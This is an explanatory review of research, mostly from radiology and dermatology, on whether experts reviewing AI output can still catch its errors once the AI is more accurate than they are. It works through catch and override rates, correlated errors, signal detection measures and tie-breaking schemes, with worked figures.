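# Human expertise as a check on AI that outperforms experts

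## Why could experts catch AI errors, and what changes when the AI is better?

In expert review, a qualified person checks the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, courts and software companies use it as a safeguard, assuming that the reviewer knows enough to recognise a wrong answer. That assumption was easy to accept when specialists were more accurate than the systems they checked. In a growing number of tasks, specialists are no longer more accurate, and research, mostly from medicine, offers evidence on which errors they can still catch.

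Suppose an AI system marks a nodule (a small round growth) on a patient's chest X-ray, but the mark is wrong because the overlapping shadows of two ribs only look like a growth. A radiologist can catch the error in two ways. She can read the film herself, judge the lung to be clear, and notice that her answer differs from the system's. Or she can look where the system's arrow points and see the ribs. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suspect that this kind of overlap misled physicians on one of their test cases.

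Solving the case independently helps only if the radiologist is right where the system is wrong. Inspecting the system's reasons can require less expertise, because she may recognise a bad argument for a diagnosis even in a case she could not have solved alone. But the flaw has to be visible, and a reviewer who starts from someone else's diagnosis tends to look for features that fit it. With either method, she needs a *knowledge edge*, which is something she knows about the case that lets her recognise the error.

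*Reliance* means acting on AI advice; accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. An *override* occurs when a reviewer replaces the AI's answer with her own. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that she replaces with the right answer, and the false-override rate is the share of its correct answers that she replaces with a wrong one. *Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. All of these depend on a *reference standard*, the answer that counts as correct, which is sometimes a biopsy result but often the opinion of other experts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used invented breast-imaging cases, which have no biopsy, so two radiologists decided the right answers by agreement.

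### How experts and novices respond to wrong advice

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases that came with a proposed diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the proposals, but some participants read that they came from an AI model and the others that they came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

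Whether the advice was right mattered a great deal. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. Each physician saw exactly two wrong diagnoses, so these shares imply that radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%. The true catch rate may be lower, because the scoring counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. No physicians made diagnoses without advice, so the experiment cannot distinguish those misled by the advice from those who would have erred on their own.

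*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same cases, tested 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists who received only correct advice. For half of the cases, arrows on the image marked the region behind the diagnosis. The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% and the radiologists' by 3.41%, though the radiologists' gain could have been chance. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and advice labeled as coming from an AI reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 88.0% of radiologists who saw no arrows and advice labeled as coming from a human.

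Every AI proposal in this experiment was correct, so a physician who accepted them all unread would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measures what people gain by accepting good advice, and it doesn't establish that AI lifts a generalist to the specialist's level. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have accepted bad advice too.

In some smaller studies, experienced readers resisted AI errors much better than inexperienced ones. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside suggestions from a purported AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, a smaller but still large drop. Two other studies found that AI errors barely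 affected experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63% (each group supplied only 30 such readings). Dusunceli Atman and colleagues tested 20 radiology residents on written reports with misleading risk estimates. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was not, while advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3%.

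The wider literature gives less support than these results do to the idea that experts resist bad advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, screened 5,850 articles and kept 45, each with at least 30 clinicians. Expertise was the factor studied most often, in 34 of the 45. Nine studies found that AI help improved experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Experts agreed with the AI less often in five studies, while another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and one of them is the 2021 X-ray experiment. The three small studies above, where the gradient looks steepest, each had fewer than 30 participants.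 Jackson and colleagues excluded studies that small because effects of personal characteristics seldom generalise from so few people.

A large study supports the review's finding. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared 140 radiologists with and without AI help on 324 chest X-ray cases. Years of experience, a subspecialty in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Neither did unaided skill, when the analysis measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Measuring both on the same cases made weaker readers falsely appear to gain most, because a radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will tend to do better on it the second time, with or without help. The AI's own errors, however, worsened performance overall and on half of the individual findings.

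This evidence is about the overall benefit of AI help and only indirectly about catching errors, so it does not refute the smaller studies. Together, the findings suggest that specialist knowledge sometimes protects against wrong advice, that the amount of protection varies widely by task, and that job title and years in practice are poor predictors of who has it.

### Three meanings of "outperforms"

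Nearly all of this work assumes that reviewers know more than the system about at least some of its mistakes. Whether that assumption still holds depends on what people mean by an AI "outperforming experts."

When people say an AI outperforms experts, they most often mean that it gets more cases right on average. Current systems have done this on a number of medical tasks. Jackson and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot working alone beat physicians at diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to the chatbot did no better than those without it. In a 2026 study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1-preview also outperformed physicians on similar reasoning tasks. An experiment with school tutors, discussed below, shows the same pattern outside medicine.

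Higher average accuracy does not establish that an AI is more accurate on every kind of case, which is a much stronger claim. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) studied the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, from chest X-rays. The algorithms were more accurate than the physicians on average, but physicians' judgement improved on the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a subset the method could identify in advance. The study tested the image classifiers of its time, and a stronger model might shrink that subset. Newer evidence still shows that performance varies with the setting. The 2026 meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, on a layered form of mammography, traced much of the disagreement between studies to whether they came from Europe or North America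 and whether researchers had tested on outside data. A system that outperforms experts in one hospital may do worse than them in another, and the stronger claim remains unproven in clinical medicine.

The third meaning is that the system gives answers experts can no longer evaluate. The radiologist could neither reach the answer herself nor follow the reasons for it. This is hard to detect in medical studies because so many of them use expert opinion as the reference standard. In the breast-imaging study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, an answer that was right for reasons the two radiologists could not follow would have counted as an error. Chess and Go provide the clearest examples so far, because the result of the game, rather than an expert's opinion, shows who was right.

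### The expert as a relative novice

An AI only has to be more accurate on average to weaken the case for expert review. In the experiments above, a novice is someone less accurate than the source of the advice, so an expert becomes a *relative novice* when the AI is more accurate than she is, even though she knows as much as before. Her position is then roughly that of the emergency physician receiving a radiologist's opinion. When she solves a case independently and gets a different answer from the AI, she is now more often the one who is wrong, and how much more often depends on how accurate each of them is. Inspecting the AI's reasons may remain useful for longer, as long as she can follow them. On average, she would do best to accept more of the AI's advice, as Jackson and colleagues conclude for clinicians who perform poorly relative to the AI, but she would then also let more of its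 errors through.

This is an argument by analogy, and the analogy fits what experts can catch better than how they behave. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Working alone, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the lay people 71.4%, a difference well within chance. The AI that advised them was right 80% of the time. By accuracy, then, both groups were novices, but only the lay people behaved like novices, following the AI more often than the tutors did. When the AI gave only a verdict and it was wrong, lay people ended up wrong in 75.5% of cases and tutors in 66.0%. When the verdict was right, lay people ended up wrong in 13.4% of cases and tutors in 20.6%. Over the whole experiment, the lay people scored higher, 74.7% against 71.2%, and neither group matched the AI.

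The tutors had no general advantage in accuracy, so that cannot explain their resistance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and attribute such resistance mainly to confidence, because people who feel competent discount advice even when it is better than their own judgement. If that is right, experts will keep overriding AI after they are no longer more accurate than it is. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found a similar pattern in a professional dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered the participants' accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for lay people in an art task, but the dermatology participants also took up helpful advice less readily. Both the tasks and the people differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

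The relative-novice inference has a weak point, which is that it treats accuracy as if it were information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show with a small model how the two come apart. Let the outcome be

Y = X + U + noise,

where X is what the hospital's records contain and U is what only the physician can observe, such as how the patient looks and talks. The algorithm sees X and uses it precisely. The physician sees both but uses them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own. For many plausible distributions of X and U the algorithm is much the more accurate of the two. Her judgement nevertheless carries a trace of U, and no algorithm confined to X can recover it, however good it becomes.

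Alur and colleagues then tested real decisions for such a trace. They paired emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who nearly matched on nine recorded risk factors. For each pair, they tossed a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge, and they repeated this shuffle many times. If physicians used only the recorded factors, the shuffled decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, so the physicians knew something that the standard risk score did not contain, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were.

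The 2024 paper turns this into a method for combining the two. It groups together patients whom the available algorithms cannot distinguish. Within such a group S, every model f in the chosen class has at most a tiny covariance with the outcome: |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α. If the physician's prediction Ŷ varies with the outcome inside that group, Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear correction based on Ŷ has a lower squared error than every model in the class, by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Where the physician's predictions add nothing, the covariance is zero and the method does not use them.

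So a reviewer can be less accurate than the AI overall and still know things it doesn't about particular cases. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on what information developers give the AI, since one that receives the conversation with the patient and the physician's notes misses less of U. It also matters whether the physician can use her advantage. The statistical test detects her information across hundreds of past decisions whose outcomes are known. At the bedside, she has only one disagreement with the AI and no indication of whether it comes from U or from noise.

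## What is an expert's disagreement worth when the AI is usually right?

A physician who knows how accurate she and the AI usually are can work out her odds of being right in even a single disagreement.

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a growth is cancerous. Call the expert's accuracy H and the AI's accuracy A, and assume that their errors are independent, so that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest. With only two possible answers, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. She is right and the AI wrong in a share H(1 − A) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share A(1 − H). When they disagree, the chance that she is right is therefore

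H(1 − A) / [H(1 − A) + A(1 − H)].

Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and the AI 95%. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 230 times. The expert will be right in 40 of those disagreements and the AI in 190, so she has a 17% chance of being right when they disagree. If the AI were right 70% of the time, her chance would be 63%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Her odds of being right on a case are 4 to 1 and the AI's are 19 to 1, so her odds in a disagreement are 4 to 19. This is why the AI's last few points of accuracy matter so much. If its accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, its odds become 99 to 1, and her chance of being right when they disagree drops from about 17% to about 4%.

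### When review helps

Reviewers do not insist on every disagreement, so their effect on accuracy depends on the catch rate c and the false-override rate f. A share 1 − f of the AI's correct answers survives review, and the reviewer repairs a share c of its errors. Accuracy after review is

A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c.

This exceeds A only if the repairs, (1 − A)c, outnumber the newly introduced errors, Af. In other words, review beats the AI alone only if

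c/f > A/(1 − A).

The right-hand side is again the AI's odds of being right, so at 95% accuracy a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. The second column is for the expert described above, who is right 80% of the time.

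| AI accuracy | Chance that the 80% expert is right in a disagreement | c/f needed | Errors repaired | Errors introduced | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 2.3 | 150 | 35 | +115 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 90% | 31% | 9 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 95% | 17% | 19 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 |
| 99% | 4% | 99 | 5 | 49.5 | −44.5 |

This reviewer's ratio stays at 10, so she stops helping once the AI is about 91% accurate. Above that, she does more harm than good even though her skill hasn't changed, because a better AI leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct answers to overturn.

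If an expert always replaced the AI's answer with her own independent one, c would equal H, f would equal 1 − H, and the condition would reduce to H > A. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she can improve on it only by choosing well when to override it. Otherwise she would do better to accept every answer, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why a human is involved at all.

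Psychologists met the same problem decades ago. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than going by the base rate (how common the condition is) alone. A reviewer of a very accurate AI is in effect a test for a rare condition, an AI error. Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* sets out the usual formula for the share of positive tests that are correct in psychological diagnosis. Applied to a reviewer, it gives the share of overrides that are right as (1 − A)c / [(1 − A)c + Af]. For the reviewer in the table, that share is 71% when the AI is 80% accurate, 34% at 95% and 9% at 99%.

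Reviewers can fall short of the required ratio even when the AI is far from perfect. Averages over ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) imply a ratio of about 2.5, below the 3.3 required for an AI that was right 77% of the time.

### When both fail on the same cases

Independence is an unrealistic assumption. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, so the expert and the AI tend to fail on some of the same cases. If both are wrong in a share J of cases, she alone is right in (1 − A) − J of them and the AI alone in (1 − H) − J. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, relate J to the correlation ρ between the two sets of errors:

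J = (1 − H)(1 − A) + ρ√[H(1 − H)A(1 − A)].

For the 80% expert and the 95% AI, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises J, the share of cases both get wrong, from 1% to 3.6%. She is then right on only 28% of the AI's errors, down from 80%, and her chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 17% to 8%. If the two were equally accurate, that chance would stay at 50% and they would disagree less often. Shared errors lower her chance here because the AI makes so few errors that a small rise in J removes most of the ones she could catch.

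Even in the best possible arrangement, where she is right on every case that the AI gets wrong, she would be wrong in most of their disagreements. In 1,000 cases, she could correct all 50 of the AI's errors, but she would make 200 errors of her own, all on cases that the AI got right. She would be right in only 50 of 250 disagreements, or 20%. Knowing the right answer whenever the AI is wrong is not enough if she cannot tell those cases from the ones where she is wrong herself.

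In two studies, the errors of people and AI overlapped more than chance would predict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with the majority answers of lay people on questions that ranged from factual knowledge to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of them and the people on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors on tasks related to AI oversight. Panels of three crowd workers were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time on items that the AI got wrong. Neither study tested specialists, whose errors might overlap with an AI's more or less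 than these did.

A second human may share even more of the first one's errors than a machine does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and older image classifiers sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a machine's, and about 0.7 between two people's. A person paired with a machine could therefore beat two people or two machines, but only if the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. The higher the correlation between them, the closer their accuracy had to be.

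Showing reviewers the AI's answer can also create new overlap between their mistakes and the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw three candidate answers from the model were right on only 20.6% of the items that the model got wrong when tested alone, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. We would expect such a drop if raters adopted the model's mistakes, but the study did not establish that the help caused it.

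Making an AI's errors less like people's may do little to improve their combined forecasts. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of human and language-model forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social-science experiments. The first correlation is probably high largely because a surprise makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the combined forecasts hardly improved.

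### When the expert is surer of some cases

So far the expert has had the same 80% chance of being right on every case. Real experts find some cases obvious and others baffling, which helps them choose when to override the AI. Suppose the expert recognises 200 of the 1,000 cases as clear and is right on 99% of them, but is right on only about 75% of the other 800. Her overall accuracy is still 80%. The AI is right 95% of the time on both kinds.

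If she insists on her own answer in every case, the number of correct answers falls by 150. If she insists only in the clear cases, she corrects 9.9 of the AI's 10 errors there and introduces 1.9, for a net gain of 8. Her catch rate over all 1,000 cases drops from 80% to about 20%, but her false-override rate drops from 20% to 0.2%, so the ratio of the first to the second rises from 4 to 99. It can therefore be the right policy for a reviewer to leave most of a very accurate AI's errors uncorrected.

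The gain depends on the AI still making mistakes in the cases she finds clear. If it is right on 99.5% of those 200, it makes only one error, and her overrides lose about one more correct answer than they gain. So she needs to be more accurate than the AI on the cases she picks, and her confidence doesn't guarantee that she is.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who weighs AI advice perfectly never does worse with it than without it. By the same logic, she would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could always accept its answer, so she does worse only when she weighs the two judgements badly.

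People's confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. On the most distorted pictures, Steyvers and colleagues raised the accuracy of their human–machine combination from 70.7% to 72.2% by adding people's ratings of their own confidence (low, medium or high). In the harder tasks that Shi and colleagues used, agreement within the panel was a weaker guide, scoring 0.64 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

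### When there are more than two answers

A physician choosing among ten diagnoses can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong diagnosis herself. Suppose she is right half the time and the AI is right 60% of the time, and that each picks at random among the nine wrong diagnoses when it errs. When they disagree, she is right 30% of the time, the AI is right 44% of the time, and neither is right 26% of the time. On a yes/no question with the same accuracies, she would be right in 40% of disagreements.

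Agreement, however, becomes much more informative when there are more possible answers. At these accuracies, two independent judges who agree on a yes/no question would be right 60% of the time. If they agreed on one of ten possible diagnoses, they would be right 93% of the time, because they would seldom choose the same wrong one by chance. Shared errors remove much of this benefit, since a misleading scan tends to lead everyone to the same wrong diagnosis.

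More possible answers also make a given catch rate harder to reach, because the reviewer has to notice the error and then find the right replacement. If she spots half of the AI's errors but can correct only 60% of those, c falls from 50% to 30%. With f still at 5%, she stops helping when the AI reaches about 86% accuracy instead of 91%. She may fail to choose the right answer even when it is shown to her. In the study by Shi and colleagues, when the model's top answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% in one about emotional conversations.

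The formulas also omit a possible benefit of exchanging information. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a human and an AI who do so may settle on an answer that neither first proposed. A reviewer who knows only that something is wrong can also order another test, but a simple count of right and wrong final answers leaves out that benefit.

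### When some errors cost more

Counting correct answers treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan as equally bad. To allow for the difference, let K be the harm avoided when the reviewer repairs an AI error and k the harm done when she introduces one. Review is worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if (1 − A)cK exceeds Afk, or

c/f > [A/(1 − A)] × (k/K).

Suppose an AI has read 1,000 mammograms as clear, but 10 of the women have cancer. The reviewer from the table finds 5 of the cancers and recalls about 50 healthy women for further tests. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 94.6%. But if missing a cancer is as bad as 20 unnecessary recalls, her review is still worthwhile, because it prevents harm equal to 100 unnecessary recalls and causes only about 50.

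The reverse holds when the AI reports a cancer and the reviewer considers dismissing it. A wrong override then means a missed cancer, so K and k change places and she needs much stronger grounds to overrule the AI. She should therefore overrule "clear" readily and "cancer" rarely, judging each case by the AI's accuracy for that kind of answer.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for overriding the AI in a single case. Byun and Wilder analyse a decision-maker who should invest in a project only when its chance of success exceeds the ratio of its cost to its payoff. Similarly, an expert reviewing the AI's answer should override it when the chance that it is wrong exceeds k/(K + k), which is about 5% if K is 20 times k. On the earlier figures, she should therefore act on a disagreement that gives her a 17% chance of being right, but not on one that gives her a 4% chance.

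Reviewers are harder to judge by their accuracy when some errors are worse than others. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people advised by a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves, and they resisted its accusations even when it was confident. If a false accusation is much worse than an undetected lie, their resistance may have been worth some of the lost accuracy, but the scores don't show whether participants resisted for that reason.

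The value of an expert's disagreement also depends on how often she catches serious errors, which may differ from how often she catches errors overall. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare workers who decided which calls to pursue with the help of a risk score that the software sometimes miscalculated. They were more likely to override the score when it was badly wrong. A reviewer who misses many small errors can still be worth having if she can recognize the large ones and stop them.

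Reviewing also takes the expert's time. When an AI is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake has to read 100 cases on average to correct one error. That much reading may be reasonable to find a cancer, but it is a lot to correct a misfiled invoice.

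## Can experts tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice?

To find out whether experts can recognise bad advice, researchers have to separate *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, from a general readiness to accept advice. The share of errors a reviewer catches is not enough to measure discrimination. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything that contradicts her can catch most of an AI's errors without recognising any of them, but she will also reject correct answers.

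Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separately measure an expert's ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and her tendency to accept advice. Suppose that when the AI contradicts her, she finds its advice convincing to varying degrees and accepts it if it passes a certain threshold. Correct advice convinces her more on average, but she finds some incorrect advice more convincing than some correct advice. Her discrimination, d′, is the difference between how convincing she finds correct and incorrect advice on average, in standard deviations. Her response bias, b, describes where she sets the threshold. It is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

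Researchers calculate both from her hit rate HR, the share of correct advice she accepts, and her false-alarm rate FAR, the share of incorrect advice she accepts:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

b = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An expert who accepts 84% of correct advice and 50% of incorrect advice has a d′ of about 1, as does a colleague who accepts 50% of correct advice and 16% of incorrect advice. The colleague rejects far more incorrect advice only because she has a higher threshold for accepting any advice.

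### Disagreements in ten datasets

Berger and colleagues applied this theory to ten datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and growths in the colon, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines and predicting which offenders the police would arrest again. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

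People rejected 80% of the incorrect advice, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice, so they resisted wrong advice mostly because they tended to reject advice in general. The two averages imply a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of about 0.4 and a bias toward rejection of about 0.6. Someone with that d′ who saw one correct and one incorrect piece of advice would find the correct one more convincing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

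These averages are approximate because, in four of the datasets, separate groups of people answered with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how many had changed their minds. They set the acceptance rate to zero wherever the comparison gave an impossible value or nobody in the unaided group had disagreed with the AI, which may have understated how often people accepted the advice.

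Low discrimination and a high threshold for accepting advice need different remedies. In the hotel-review task, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have gained a lot by accepting more advice, without getting better at judging it. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's threshold was already close to neutral there, so only much better discrimination would have helped them.

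Only 150 of the 1,229 participants were clinicians: 129 dermatologists and 21 endoscopists, 11 of whom had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The rest were lay people. The AI was right only 77% of the time on average, and 52% in the headline task. The study's averages therefore mostly describe lay people advised by a mediocre AI. Berger and colleagues split participants by their unaided accuracy and found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used advice, but they compared participants within each task, not specialists with the public.

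### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues also tested a method in which nobody has to evaluate advice. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by recombining judgments that people had made without AI. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

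In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people adopted correct advice. But in disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong.

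Because the AI was right on 77% of cases, the method gained about 8 correct answers per 100 cases and lost about 2.7. It would lose its advantage if leaving an AI error uncorrected were about three times as harmful as overturning a correct answer, and a missed cancer can easily be that much worse than an unnecessary recall.

The method also takes more work. The first person has to judge every case without help, and a second person has to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. Hospitals could save the most skilled people for breaking ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better than with AI advice when someone from the strongest third broke the tie. When the tie-breaker was as weak as they were, they did about a point worse than with AI advice.

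As the AI improves, even this method eventually falls behind the AI working alone. If everyone's errors are independent, its accuracy is

HA + H²(1 − A) + H(1 − H)A,

where H is each person's accuracy and A is the AI's. The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and where the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. The people can change the AI's answer only by agreeing with each other against it, so the method beats the AI alone only if

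[H/(1 − H)]² > A/(1 − A).

If two experts are each right 80% of the time, the odds that they are right when they agree are 16 to 1. Following them when they agree, and the AI when they don't, therefore improves on an AI that is up to about 94% accurate. With a 95% accurate AI, this method is right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. The limit is lower if the two experts tend to make the same mistakes.

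### How specialists handle advice

Specialists advised by a more accurate AI did much better in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Three professors of otology (the study of the ear) and ten residents diagnosed 100 images taken inside the ear, choosing one of two diseases or neither for each image. Three months later they diagnosed the same images again with the AI's answers. The AI was wrong on five images, so the three professors had 15 chances between them to correct an error, and each group of five residents had 25. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's published counts.

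| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their first one | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting the AI's answer | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| AI errors corrected (minimum) | 11 of 15 | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

When the AI's answer differed from their first one, the professors accepted about 48 of 62 correct answers and 2 of 14 incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with roughly 1 for junior residents. Yet most of the professors' rejections were wrong. The AI was right in about four-fifths of these disagreements, so rejecting even a modest share of its correct answers produced more bad rejections than good ones. The share of rejections that are right depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, so it is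 a poor measure of how well experts tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Senior residents did slightly better on that measure partly because they rejected the AI's answers less often.

These results come from only three professors and five wrong answers. The researchers also dropped every image on which two experienced otologists had disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Readers spent a median of three seconds on an image. In 33 readings, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with their first answer, so some apparent acceptance or rejection of advice may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

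A much larger study found that dermatologists could barely tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, who averaged about 15 years of experience, to rate 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate and made its ratings wrong for five lesions chosen at random. The dermatologists were right 63% of the time before seeing the AI's rating and 65% of the time after.

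When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). These rates overstate how readily they followed incorrect advice relative to correct advice, because the scoring counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A small move towards incorrect advice could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a small move from the wrong end of the scale towards correct advice often left the answer wrong. The dermatologists moved the slider slightly further towards the AI's answer when it was correct than when it was incorrect. Their discrimination between correct and incorrect advice was probably close to zero, but not negative.

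Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI a little less and followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they had a higher threshold for accepting advice, but there is no sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. In an evaluation that included only wrong advice, they would have seemed better at catching errors.

The ear specialists may have been much more willing to change their answers because they had given their first ones three months earlier, while the dermatologists saw the AI's advice next to a rating they had just made. Differences in the tasks and in the accuracy of the two AIs could also explain the gap, so it does not show that ear specialists are better judges of AI than dermatologists are.

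### Learning that the AI is wrong

Experts might get better with practice at telling correct advice from incorrect advice if they found out which advice had been wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians unusually good conditions for learning this. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After every decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

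The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

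The physicians' own decisions limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, the average physician left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered anyway, so a lack of evidence cannot fully explain the second experiment's results.

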